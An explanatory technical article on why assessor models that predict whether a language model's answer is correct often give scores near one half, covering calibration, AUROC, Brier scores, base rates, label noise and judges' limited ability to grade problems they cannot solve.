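# Why models that predict whether an answer is correct often give scores near one half

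## What an assessor model is and what its score means

An assessor model is a machine-learning model that estimates how likely another model's answer is to be correct. The model that gives the answer is called the subject model, and in most current work it is a large language model. For each answer, the assessor outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 should mean an 80% chance that the answer is correct. Many assessors give correct and incorrect answers nearly the same score, which tends to be near 0.5 when the subject gets about half of its questions right.

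To test an assessor, researchers label each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is incorrect, usually with the help of a reference answer. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses the common methods: exact string matching, software that checks whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, a language model that compares the subject's answer with the reference, and, for programming tasks, running the code against test cases. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) counted refusals and empty responses as incorrect, so a low score from their assessor can mean a refusal as well as a mistake. The task is hard because an assessor in use has no reference answer.

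The simplest use of the scores is abstention, where the system declines to answer if the score is below some threshold. The system can also pass low-scoring questions to a more reliable model or to a person, as Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) suggest in *PredictaBoard*. When a subject produces several candidate answers, the scores can be used to pick one, a procedure usually called best-of-N sampling and described in *FUSE* (2026). The potential gain from this is large. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled recorded attempts at Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, and found at least one success on 98.9% of the tasks, which is the share a perfect selector would solve. Finally, the scores can decide which answers a human checks first. This seems to help less, since even with Hayes and colleagues' assessor, which is a good one, reviewers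 would have to examine 79% of the responses to bring accuracy up to 95%.

All of these uses run on differences between scores. If every answer gets 0.5, a threshold either lets everything through or stops everything.

### Question-only and answer-reading assessors

The term "assessor model" comes from *Training on the Test Set* (Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, 2022). It refers to a conditional probability estimator, trained on test results, that takes a description of an AI system and of a new problem and outputs a probability for each possible result. The paper proposes that every deployed system should come with one. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) describes an assessor as external to the AI system it assesses and able to predict that system's performance without running it.

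This kind of assessor is question-only, meaning it receives the question but never the subject's answer. According to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), any standard binary classifier can serve as an assessor, from a random forest to a fine-tuned language model. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used an OpenAI embedding model to turn the text of each question into a list of 3,072 numbers, then trained a classifier on those numbers and the subject's past successes and failures.

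An answer-reading assessor sees both the question and the answer. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude such models from their benchmark and use "assessor" only for models that see just the question. The broader sense is more convenient here because both kinds can give near-identical scores. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction within a single language model. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to a particular answer being correct, and P(IK), for "I know", is the probability it assigns to answering a question correctly, without reference to any particular answer. In that paper the models assessed themselves, whereas an assessor is separate from the model it assesses.

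A question-only assessor gives the same score to every answer that a given subject might produce to a given question, so at best it sorts questions by how hard they are for that subject. An answer-reading assessor can in principle detect a mistake on an easy question.

Most assessors that read the answer are either verifiers, which are trained on labelled answers, or judges, which are general-purpose language models prompted to grade. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) draws much the same distinction, but usage varies. Kwok and colleagues apply "verifier" to a prompted language model with no extra training, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* applies it to graders that are given the reference answer.

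Hayes and colleagues' assessor, Pinocchio, is a verifier. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 32,419 labelled responses from seven subject models. It predicts one of two tokens, which stand for "correct" and "incorrect", and its score is the probability of the "correct" token divided by the combined probability of both. A judge can produce a score in nearly the same way. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability a judge places on "yes" by the total for "yes" and "no". Other judges write out a number or a verdict.

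### Ten scored answers

The quality of a set of scores depends on several properties that are easy to confuse. The table below shows ten invented answers from one subject, with scores from three invented assessors.

| Answer | Correct? | Assessor A | Assessor B | Assessor C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.9 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 2 | yes | 0.9 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 3 | yes | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 4 | no | 0.7 | 0.49 | 1 |
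| 5 | yes | 0.6 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 6 | no | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 7 | yes | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 8 | no | 0.4 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 9 | no | 0.2 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 10 | no | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0 |

The base rate is the share of the subject's answers that are correct, here 5 out of 10, or 0.5. It depends on the subject and the set of questions, not on the assessor.

Discrimination is the degree to which correct answers get higher scores than incorrect ones. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Five correct and five incorrect answers make 25 pairs. Assessor A scores the correct answer higher in 19 pairs, the same in 3 and lower in 3, so its AUROC is (19 + 1.5) / 25 = 0.82. A perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. Because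 AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, squaring all of A's scores would leave it at 0.82, and scores need not be probabilities to have a high AUROC.

An assessor is calibrated if its scores match how often the answers are correct. For example, about 70% of the answers it scores 0.7 should be correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far an assessor is from this. Answers are grouped into bins by score, and the ECE is the average gap between a bin's mean score and its accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Assessor A gives each of five scores to two answers. Its accuracy is 1 at a score of 0.9, 0.5 at scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and 0 at a score of 0.2. With one bin per score, the gaps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.14.

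That figure depends on the binning. With two bins, split at 0.5, the same ten scores have an ECE of 0.06, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, so small differences in ECE between studies probably mean very little.

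The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, so lower is better. Answer 1 contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, answer 4 contributes (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, and the average over all ten is 0.172. Poor calibration and poor discrimination both raise it, and a later section separates the two contributions. A natural baseline is an assessor that ignores its input and always outputs the base rate. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that if the base rate is q, this assessor gets a Brier score of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when half the answers are correct. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.153 for Jev, a commercial model, on deciding whether source text supports a claim, compared with 0.250 for always answering one half. For a subject that is right 90% of the time, the baseline is 0.09, so a Brier score of 0.153 would be worse than always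 outputting the base rate.

### Two meanings of one half

A score of 0.5 applies to a single answer. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025), for example, a judge must reply "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I am not sure", which count as 1, 0 and 0.5. An AUROC of 0.5 applies to a whole set of scores and means that ranking the answers by score doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Neither implies the other, as assessors B and C show. The comparison below adds a fourth assessor, D, which gives all ten answers a score of 0.5.

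| Assessor | Scores | AUROC | Brier score | ECE (ten equal-width bins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.172 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.45 to 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.221 | 0.47 |
| C | only 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| D | always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 |

B gives every correct answer a higher score than every incorrect one, even though all its scores lie within 0.05 of one half. But it is poorly calibrated, because the answers it scores around 0.53 are all correct and those it scores around 0.47 are all wrong. Recalibration, which means fitting a rule on labelled examples to turn raw scores into probabilities, would fix this completely. The rule could simply replace every score above 0.5 with 1 and every score below 0.5 with 0.

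C's scores carry no information about whether an answer is correct, even though they are all 0 or 1. C gives a 1 to three of the five correct answers and to three of the five incorrect ones. Of the 25 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, the correct one scores higher in 6, lower in 6 and the same in 13. Recalibration can't help, because half of the answers scored 1 are correct, and so are half of those scored 0. How widely scores vary is therefore a poor guide to how much information they hold.

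D has an ECE of zero, the best possible, but its scores don't distinguish any answer from any other. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*. If one version of a model is right 50% of the time and another 70%, a constant score of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated on the pooled answers but off by 0.1 for each version.

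Real models can also rank answers well while being badly calibrated. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* reports an AUROC of 0.811 and an ECE of 0.331 for the probabilities that a model called Microsoft-Decision-1 attached to its own answers. Those probabilities were too high, whereas B's are too close to one half, but both sets rank answers well.

### The puzzle and four explanations

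Weak discrimination is common. Pacchiardi and colleagues paired each of 41 language models with 12 question-only assessors on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Most pairs did slightly better or slightly worse than a random or constant assessor, and the few good ones had an AUROC near 0.7. Assessors that see the answer can also discriminate poorly. Hayes and colleagues ran a prompted judge over 1,953 responses, and it had an AUROC of 0.532 and a Brier score of 0.257. About 52% of the responses were correct, so a constant score at that base rate would have had a slightly better Brier score, just under 0.250.

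These AUROCs show that the scores of correct and incorrect answers overlap heavily, but they don't show where on the scale the scores lie, which depends partly on the base rate. If an assessor can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones, the constant score with the lowest Brier score is the base rate. An uninformative but well-calibrated assessor will therefore give scores near 0.5 for a subject that is right half of the time, and near 0.9 for one that is right nine times in ten.

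The pattern is also not universal. The verifier in *UniScale* (2026) gave correct answers an average score of 0.88, with many close to 1, and incorrect answers an average of 0.60, for an AUROC of 0.807. Pinocchio reached an AUROC of 0.863 on the same responses on which the prompted judge did poorly. Part of its advantage came from labels naming the benchmark and the subject model, but it still reached 0.813 without them. So at least for those responses, the text contained considerable usable evidence that the judge's scores didn't reflect.

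The literature contains four explanations for scores near one half, and more than one may apply to the same assessor. First, the assessor may not see enough information to determine whether the answer is right, so the best estimate it can make is close to the base rate. Second, it may lack the ability to tell a right answer from a wrong one, which often takes much of the skill needed to solve the problem. Third, it may separate good answers from bad internally, but the step that turns this into a reported number may distort it, squeezing the scores together or, in other cases, clustering them near 1. Fourth, it may be inadequately trained, and could learn to discriminate if given enough labelled examples of the subject's successes and failures and a suitable training objective.

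## The view that a score near one half reflects missing information

Many assessors receive little information about whether an answer is right. A question-only assessor may have just the question and the name of the subject, and an answer-reading assessor may receive an answer about a document it has never had access to. According to the missing-information view, a nearly constant score is then the correct output, and a more confident score would be worse. The argument for this is a short piece of algebra.

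### The best score for a given chance of success

Let p be the probability that an answer is correct, given everything the assessor sees, and let q be the score. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls p the conditional correctness probability, which differs from correctness itself. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that an existing answer is either right or wrong, so its objective probability of being right is 0 or 1, but a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain. Two assessors that see different things can therefore give the same answer different scores and both be calibrated.

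With probability p the answer is correct and the squared error is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it is incorrect and the squared error is q². The expected Brier loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

*Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity, in which the expected loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where q is the score and p is the chance that the answer is right. The first term doesn't depend on the score, and the second is zero only when q = p, so the best score is p. Even that score leaves an expected loss of p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when p = 0.5. In that case, a score of 0.9 raises the expected loss to 0.41.

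Log loss, the other common training objective, has the same optimum. It equals −ln q for a correct answer and −ln(1 − q) for an incorrect one, so its expected value is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope in q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative below p and positive above it, so the minimum is at q = p. When an answer has an even chance of being correct, the expected log loss is 0.693 at a score of 0.5 and 1.204 at a score of 0.9.

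*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) calls a loss strictly proper if only the true probability minimizes its expected value. The Brier score and log loss are strictly proper, but the misclassification rate isn't. If an answer has a 0.6 probability of being correct, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as a verdict of "correct" and have an expected error rate of 0.4. So if a model is trained only to get the verdict right, there is no reason to expect its scores to be near the true probability.

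The result also covers language models that write their score as text. Li and colleagues define a loss that averages the squared error over all the numbers the model might write, weighted by the model's probability of writing each. They prove that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the available number closest to p. If the model can write only whole percentages and p = 0.667, that number is 67%.

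Suppose the input contains no information about correctness. Then p equals the base rate, b, for every answer. The best score for every answer is also b, which gives a Brier score of b(1 − b). The same holds on any fixed test set, where a constant score q has a Brier score of exactly (q − b)² + b(1 − b). The best uninformed score is therefore 0.5 only when half the answers are correct.

### Why the base rate is so often near one half

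Scores near one half result partly from how researchers choose benchmarks. Hayes and colleagues looked for benchmarks on which strong models answer 20% to 80% of the questions correctly. They avoided sets like MMLU, where accuracy is above 85%, and FrontierMath, where it is below 5%, because such sets contain too few incorrect or too few correct answers. This makes sense for training, but it also removes the cases in which an assessor could justify an extreme score just by recognising the benchmark.

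Other researchers balance the data directly. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to judge their own solutions to maths problems. Most solutions tend to be wrong early in training and right late in training, so they put equal numbers of right and wrong solutions in every batch. They also dropped questions on which every sampled solution was wrong. With no information about whether a particular solution is right, the best score to give it in a balanced batch is 0.5, whatever the model's real accuracy.

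An assessor trained on balanced data needs its scores corrected when it is used on unbalanced data. If researchers balanced the training set by discarding examples at random, Bayes' rule corrects a score s by multiplying its odds, s/(1 − s), by b/(1 − b), where b is the fraction of answers the subject gets right, and converting the result back to a probability. For a subject that is right 90% of the time, the multiplier is 9, so scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 become 0.79, 0.9 and 0.95. An assessor that gives 0.5 to nearly all the answers of a very accurate subject may therefore be giving probabilities that are right for the balanced data but too low for the subject's actual answers.

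Work on other classifiers supports this. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of methods for unbalanced data, explains that models trained on balanced data overestimate the probability of the rarer class. For an accurate subject the rarer class is mistakes, so an assessor trained on balanced data gives scores that are too low. The review also describes logistic regression experiments by Goorbergh and colleagues (2022) in which balancing didn't improve AUROC.

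*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) notes that the odds correction can't harm AUROC, since it keeps the scores in the same order. The correction is exact when examples are discarded at random, but not for SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rarer class by interpolating between real ones, because interpolation changes what the examples look like as well as how many there are. In the paper's test with SMOTE, the correction left AUROC at 0.863, and calibration didn't improve until the researchers fitted a new rule on held-out labelled data.

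A mixture of benchmarks can also have a base rate near one half without any balancing. Ergun and colleagues collected 11,251 records, each covering one AI system on one benchmark, with about 17.7 million responses overall. The average success rate was 0.507 when every benchmark counted equally.

### Adding information to an uninformed predictor

If a predictor gives scores near one half because it lacks information, then giving it more information should move the scores and lower the loss. AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* describes a competition that is a good test of this. Programs predict whether an AI system will succeed on questions from a hidden benchmark. They see the question and a description of the system, but not its answer. The organisers score the predictions each program makes after seeing 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 of the system's results on other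 questions from that benchmark.

Ergun and colleagues' entry does not use the text of the questions. It starts from an average success rate on public benchmarks, gives it the weight of two observations, and then counts successes and failures. They evaluated it on 79 public system-benchmark pairs. With no results revealed, its Brier score was 0.253 and its log loss 0.699, slightly worse than the 0.250 and 0.693 from constantly predicting 0.5. With 31 results revealed, the entry's scores fell to 0.174 and 0.518.

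This is roughly what the theory implies. If the pairs' true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a constant score of 0.5 would have an expected Brier loss of 0.25. Of that, 0.083 would come from not knowing the success rate and 0.167 from the variation in outcomes that remains once the rate is known. By Ergun and colleagues' formulas, 31 results remove all but 2/33 of the 0.083, leaving an expected loss of about 0.172. The program can't go much lower because it gives every question in a pair the same score. For the same reason, its AUROC within each pair is exactly 0.5, even though its probabilities have become much more accurate.

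Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, supplied a different kind of information. They asked Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, to estimate a system's accuracy from its name, a few facts about it and some sample questions. Without this estimate, their program gave every question 0.5 before any results were available, for a Brier score of 0.250. With it, the Brier score was 0.199 on 39 hidden pairs, although the error increased on one of the seven benchmarks.

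Shan and colleagues moved each estimate a quarter of the way toward one half, so that 0.9 became 0.8. This can be right when an estimate is unreliable, because the best score depends on how often systems with that estimate succeed. Both programs were designed to start near one half, so they demonstrate the mechanism but provide little evidence of how often it explains the scores of verifiers and judges.

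### Spread, Brier score and AUROC for a calibrated assessor

For a calibrated assessor, the spread of the scores determines how much the Brier score improves on the baseline. Among answers with score s, a share s is correct, so their expected loss is s(1 − s). The Brier score is the average of this over all answers, or the mean of s minus the mean of s². The mean score equals the base rate b, and the mean of s² equals b² plus the variance of the scores. Therefore

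Brier score = b(1 − b) − variance of the scores.

*Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) gives the more general result for strictly proper losses, whose terms include the base rate's uncertainty and a variance. The variance can't be negative, so a calibrated assessor never does worse than always giving the base rate as its score. The result also implies that a calibrated assessor with little information must have a narrow spread of scores. A later section covers the version for uncalibrated scores.

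Suppose the base rate is 0.5 and a calibrated assessor gives half the answers a score of 0.4 and the other half 0.6. Each score is 0.1 from the mean, so the variance is 0.01 and the Brier score is 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24. The higher score goes to 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the incorrect ones. A random correct answer therefore scores higher than a random incorrect one with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and ties with it with probability 0.48. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.60. With scores of 0.1 and 0.9, the same calculation gives an AUROC of 0.90 and a Brier score of 0.09.

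| Scores, each given to half the answers | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.248 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.210 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

If the two scores are 0.5 − d and 0.5 + d, the AUROC is 0.5 + d and the Brier score is 0.25 − d². Weak discrimination therefore barely lowers the Brier score. Raising the AUROC from 0.50 (no information) to 0.60 lowers it by only 0.01.

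A similar formula holds for any set of calibrated scores. Let g be the average gap between the scores of two randomly chosen answers. Then the AUROC is 0.5 + g / (4b(1 − b)), which is 0.5 + g when the base rate b is 0.5. At that base rate, an AUROC of 0.7 requires two random scores to differ by 0.2 on average. If all the scores lie between 0.45 and 0.55, the AUROC can't exceed 0.55. Assessor B in the earlier example had scores in that range and an AUROC of 1, which was possible only because it was badly calibrated.

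AUROC and the Brier score usually, but not always, rank two calibrated assessors in the same order. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers scored above each threshold against the share of incorrect answers scored above it. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the ROC curves of two calibrated forecasts cross as many times as the curves that show each forecast's loss at different decision thresholds. If the ROC curves never cross, the assessor with the higher curve also has the lower Brier score.

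Real scores can come close to the two-score example. Hayes and colleagues recalibrated the confidence that subject models had stated in words, using isotonic regression, which fits a rule that never reverses the order of the scores. The recalibrated scores were nearly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.009, and had a Brier score of 0.231 and an AUROC of 0.644. At a base rate of about 52%, that Brier score implies that the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.14. An assessor with just two scores and the same spread would have an AUROC of about 0.64. Good calibration therefore requires scores near one half when the signal is this weak.

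### Wrong labels pull scores toward one half

Scores can also move toward one half because some training labels are wrong. Hayes and colleagues, for example, used a language model to grade responses on five of their 20 benchmarks, and such a grader can make mistakes.

Suppose the labelling process flips a random share e of the labels. An answer gets the label "correct" if it is correct and its label stays the same, which has probability p(1 − e), or if it is incorrect and its label flips, which has probability (1 − p)e. The sum is

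e + (1 − 2e)p.

van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, give this formula and credit it to earlier work by Natarajan and colleagues. The best score on noisy labels is the noisy probability. At e = 0.2, scores of 0.1 and 0.9 become 0.26 and 0.74. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5, and at e = 0.5, where the labels are random, every score becomes 0.5.

As long as e is below 0.5, a higher p always means a higher score, so the ranking doesn't change. The assessor with scores of 0.26 and 0.74 still has an AUROC of 0.90 against the true labels. Its Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.116, but subtracting e from each score and dividing by 1 − 2e would restore the original scores. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the ranking result to a broad range of cases in which the chance of a flip depends on the example and its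 true label.

Noise in the training labels narrows the spread of the scores but doesn't change their order, whereas an assessor without information can't rank the answers at all. The two cases are easy to confuse if the test labels are as noisy as the training labels. The assessor in the example would then have an apparent AUROC of 0.74 and a Brier score of 0.192, so a small test set with carefully checked labels is worth having.

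The argument assumes that both kinds of grading mistake are equally likely, because only then does noise pull scores toward one half. A grader that accepts 20% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one turns p into 0.2 + 0.8p, so 0.1 rises to 0.28, but 0.9 also rises, to 0.92, which is further from one half. The argument also assumes a model flexible enough to learn the noisy probabilities. Van Rooyen and colleagues describe a result by Long and Servedio showing that, for some data, any amount of random label flipping can reduce a linear classifier trained with a standard convex loss to random guessing, so noise can destroy the ranking when the model is too limited.

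### Subjects that are right only some of the time

Language models usually produce answers with some randomness, so a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) sampled answers to the MATH500 problems from a compressed 7-billion-parameter model. Single answers were right 69.9% of the time, and the most common answer among eight was right 77.5% of the time. This gain is possible only if the model solved some problems on some attempts but not on others.

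A perfect question-only assessor would output p, the subject's chance of success on that question. In the AIMS competition, if a system attempts a question three times, the organisers count three separate outcomes, but the assessor gives one prediction for all of them. When two of the attempts succeed, the best prediction is 2/3, which still has a Brier score of 0.222.

The base rate alone isn't enough to determine how much the missing information matters. If a subject always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, a perfect question-only assessor has an AUROC of 1 and a Brier score of 0. If the subject instead has a 50% chance on every question, the base rate is still 0.5, but the best question-only assessor predicts 0.5 every time, with an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.25. If the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an assessor that predicts them exactly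 has an AUROC of 0.83 and a Brier score of 0.167. A later section covers how close real question-only assessors come to such limits.

This defence doesn't apply to an assessor that reads the answer. A right and a wrong attempt at the same question normally contain different answers, and the text may show which is right. Hayes and colleagues tested this on 397 questions that each had at least one right and one wrong response. Pinocchio tended to rank the right responses higher, which a predictor that sees only the question can't do.

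An assessor that reads the answer may still lack the facts it needs. Damani and colleagues modified HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining two passages, by removing one or both of the relevant passages from two thirds of the examples. They trained a separate classifier on the subject's reasoning and answers, and it reached an AUROC of 0.66 and a Brier score of 0.22. The subject was right 63% of the time, so predicting 0.63 for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.233. Missing evidence would explain so small an improvement, but another classifier might have done better on the same inputs.

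### A score of one half when few answers are correct

When the base rate is far from one half, a score of 0.5 can be highly informative. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of a perfectly calibrated verifier that assigns a score of 0.005 to 99% of cases and 0.5 to the remaining 1%. The base rate is therefore 0.99 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00995, or about 1%.

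In 100,000 cases, 1,000 would get a score of 0.5, and 500 of those would be correct. The other 99,000 would contain 495 correct cases. Checking only the cases scored 0.5 would therefore find about half of the correct cases by examining 1% of the total. A score of 0.5 is about 50 times the base rate here, so it is strong evidence of correctness, even though the case is as likely to be wrong as right.

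The AUROC formula gives 0.75 for this verifier. Its Brier score is 0.0074, about 25% lower than the 0.0099 from always predicting the base rate, though the absolute difference is only 0.0025.

Sadhuka and colleagues instead use the example to show that calibration doesn't limit the share of correct cases that fall below a threshold. Suppose a user wants to reject no more than 1% of the correct cases and therefore rejects everything with a score of 0.01 or less. This rejects every case scored 0.005, and those include about half of all the correct cases.

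For a subject that is right 99% of the time, a calibrated score of 0.5 means the answer is 50 times as likely to be wrong as the subject's average answer.

### How well the view fits real assessors

The view fits best where the scores are close to calibrated and nobody can do much better with the same input. Sadhuka and colleagues tested real verifiers that score an AI agent's work after each step, when the final answer may not exist yet and some uncertainty is unavoidable. On MedQA, which consists of medical exam questions, a prompted judge had an AUROC of 0.700 and an ECE of only 0.021, averaged over all steps. On maths problems, a trained verifier had almost the same AUROC, 0.692, but an ECE of 0.184. Missing information could explain the modest AUROC in both cases, but not the poor calibration in the second.

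Uninformative scores can be far from the base rate. Damani and colleagues also asked a model trained only to give correct answers to state its confidence on their version of HotPotQA. The AUROC was 0.50, and the Brier score and ECE were both 0.37. Since the model was wrong 37% of the time, it would get these same figures by always claiming to be certain. Without information about which answers were correct, the best confidence to state would have been 0.63, the share of answers that were correct. Uninformative scores are therefore at the base rate only if something, usually a suitable training loss or recalibration, brings them there.

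The prompted judge that Hayes and colleagues tested is the clearest case against the view. Its Brier score was worse than it would have been if the judge had always given the base rate, which can't happen with a calibrated assessor. Since Pinocchio extracted usable evidence from the same responses, missing information can't be the main reason for the judge's low AUROC.

The algebra alone doesn't show whether information is missing from an assessor's input or the assessor can't extract it. It applies to whatever information the assessor can extract, so an assessor that reads a flawed proof and can't find the flaw has the same best score as one that never saw the proof.

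## The view that an assessor cannot judge what it cannot solve

On this view, checking an answer takes much the same skill as producing one. An assessor may therefore lack the skill to recognize that an answer is wrong, even when the answer contains all the evidence needed to show it.

Under the missing-information view, a more capable assessor won't help, because the evidence isn't in the input. If the evidence is there but the assessor can't interpret it, a more capable one should help, and any given assessor should do better on questions it can answer than on those it can't.

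### Solving the problem or judging by plausibility

A judge can check an answer by working out its own and comparing the two. Suppose that, on questions of a given difficulty, the judge finds the right answer with probability c, whether or not the subject did. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer with probability m. If the judge accepts only answers that match its own, it accepts a share c of the right answers and a share (1 − c)m of the wrong ones.

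If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the AUROC of yes-or-no verdicts is 0.5 plus half the difference between the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers accepted. With c = 0.9 and m = 0.2, the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.94. With c = 0.3 and m = 0.4, it accepts 30% of right answers and 28% of wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.51. The subject's answers could contain the same evidence in both cases.

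A judge that can't solve the problem, or doesn't try, can still assess how plausible the answer looks. It can check whether the reasoning is fluent and consistent and whether it contains obvious errors. This works only when wrong answers have visible flaws.

Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found signs of this in *From Calculation to Adjudication*. They showed judges two solutions to a maths problem and asked whether both, one or neither was right. The judges' accuracy was often below 20% when only the weaker model's solution was right, but much higher, sometimes close to 100%, when only the stronger model's was. Simple features of style, such as sequences of parts of speech, predicted 70% to 75% of the verdicts.

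Those results don't prove that the judges relied on style, because style also varies with the subject's ability and so with how often it is right. A judge might also side with the stronger subject because both make the same mistake, which corresponds to a high m in the formula above. Both explanations imply that the judge's errors will mostly favour convincing wrong answers, and Stephan and colleagues' judges were indeed worst at recognising when both solutions were wrong. When both were right, the four best judges recognised it more than 95% of the time.

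### Questions the judge could and couldn't answer

The most direct test is to check whether a judge can answer a question and then measure how well it grades other models' answers to it. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) did this with 200 questions in *No Free Labels*. Forty were maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing benchmark, for which they had to correct 15 reference answers. The other 160 were new questions on business and finance.

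Six language models answered every question, giving 1,200 responses, and three analysts labelled each one. The researchers dropped the 13% without a clear consensus, and five of the six models then judged the rest. The table shows these models' agreement with the human labels as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement.

| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Couldn't answer, no reference | Could answer, human reference | Couldn't answer, human reference |
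|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Without a reference answer, four of the five judges had less than half as much agreement on questions they couldn't answer as on those they could. The fifth, Yi, had low agreement on both. Giving the judges a correct reference answer written by a person removed most of the difference.

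A maths problem already determines its answer, so a skilled judge would need no reference answer. This counts against the view that a reference answer is simply more information. The distinction between lacking information and lacking skill is less clear for a finance question that depends on an accounting rule, because a judge that never learned the rule lacks a fact as well as a skill.

Krumdick and colleagues also varied the reference answers, which gives better evidence about how judges work. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.46 with none, but it fell to 0.21 with references that people had edited to be wrong. With references from unrelated questions, kappa was 0.50, no lower than with none. Judges seem mostly to compare a response with whatever relevant answer they have, although a few did overrule a wrong reference.

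A judge's own answer can also serve as the reference. In a second task, judges chose between a right and a wrong response to the same question. With its own answers as references, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.78 where those answers were right and 0.14 where they were wrong. With no reference, the figures were 0.51 and 0.28. The reference clearly helped when GPT-4o's answer was right. It may have hurt when the answer was wrong, but the confidence intervals for 0.14 and 0.28 overlap.

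Good references can also make up for a large difference in ability. When grading single responses, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references had a kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o with its own references. But when judging pairs, GPT-4o had the higher kappa, 0.64 to 0.56.

### Hard questions and convincing mistakes

How well a judge does also depends on which model wrote the answers. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models answer 4,444 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning, and then had each model judge answers from all 15. They measured a problem's difficulty by the models' average success rate on it. The judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

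Judges accepted a smaller share of right answers as problems got harder, while the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no consistent trend. In their written reasoning, judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, which suggests that they rejected right answers when their own solution was wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of the rejections of right answers contained a mistake in the judge's own solution. This agrees with the formula above, in which the share of right answers accepted is c.

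The subject's ability mainly affected how well its wrong answers were judged. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger subject. Even if it had accepted every right answer from Qwen3-32B, its verdicts would have had an AUROC of only 0.585. Zhou and colleagues found that weak subjects often contradict themselves or make other surface errors. Strong subjects are more likely to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it, which makes their errors harder for a judge to notice.

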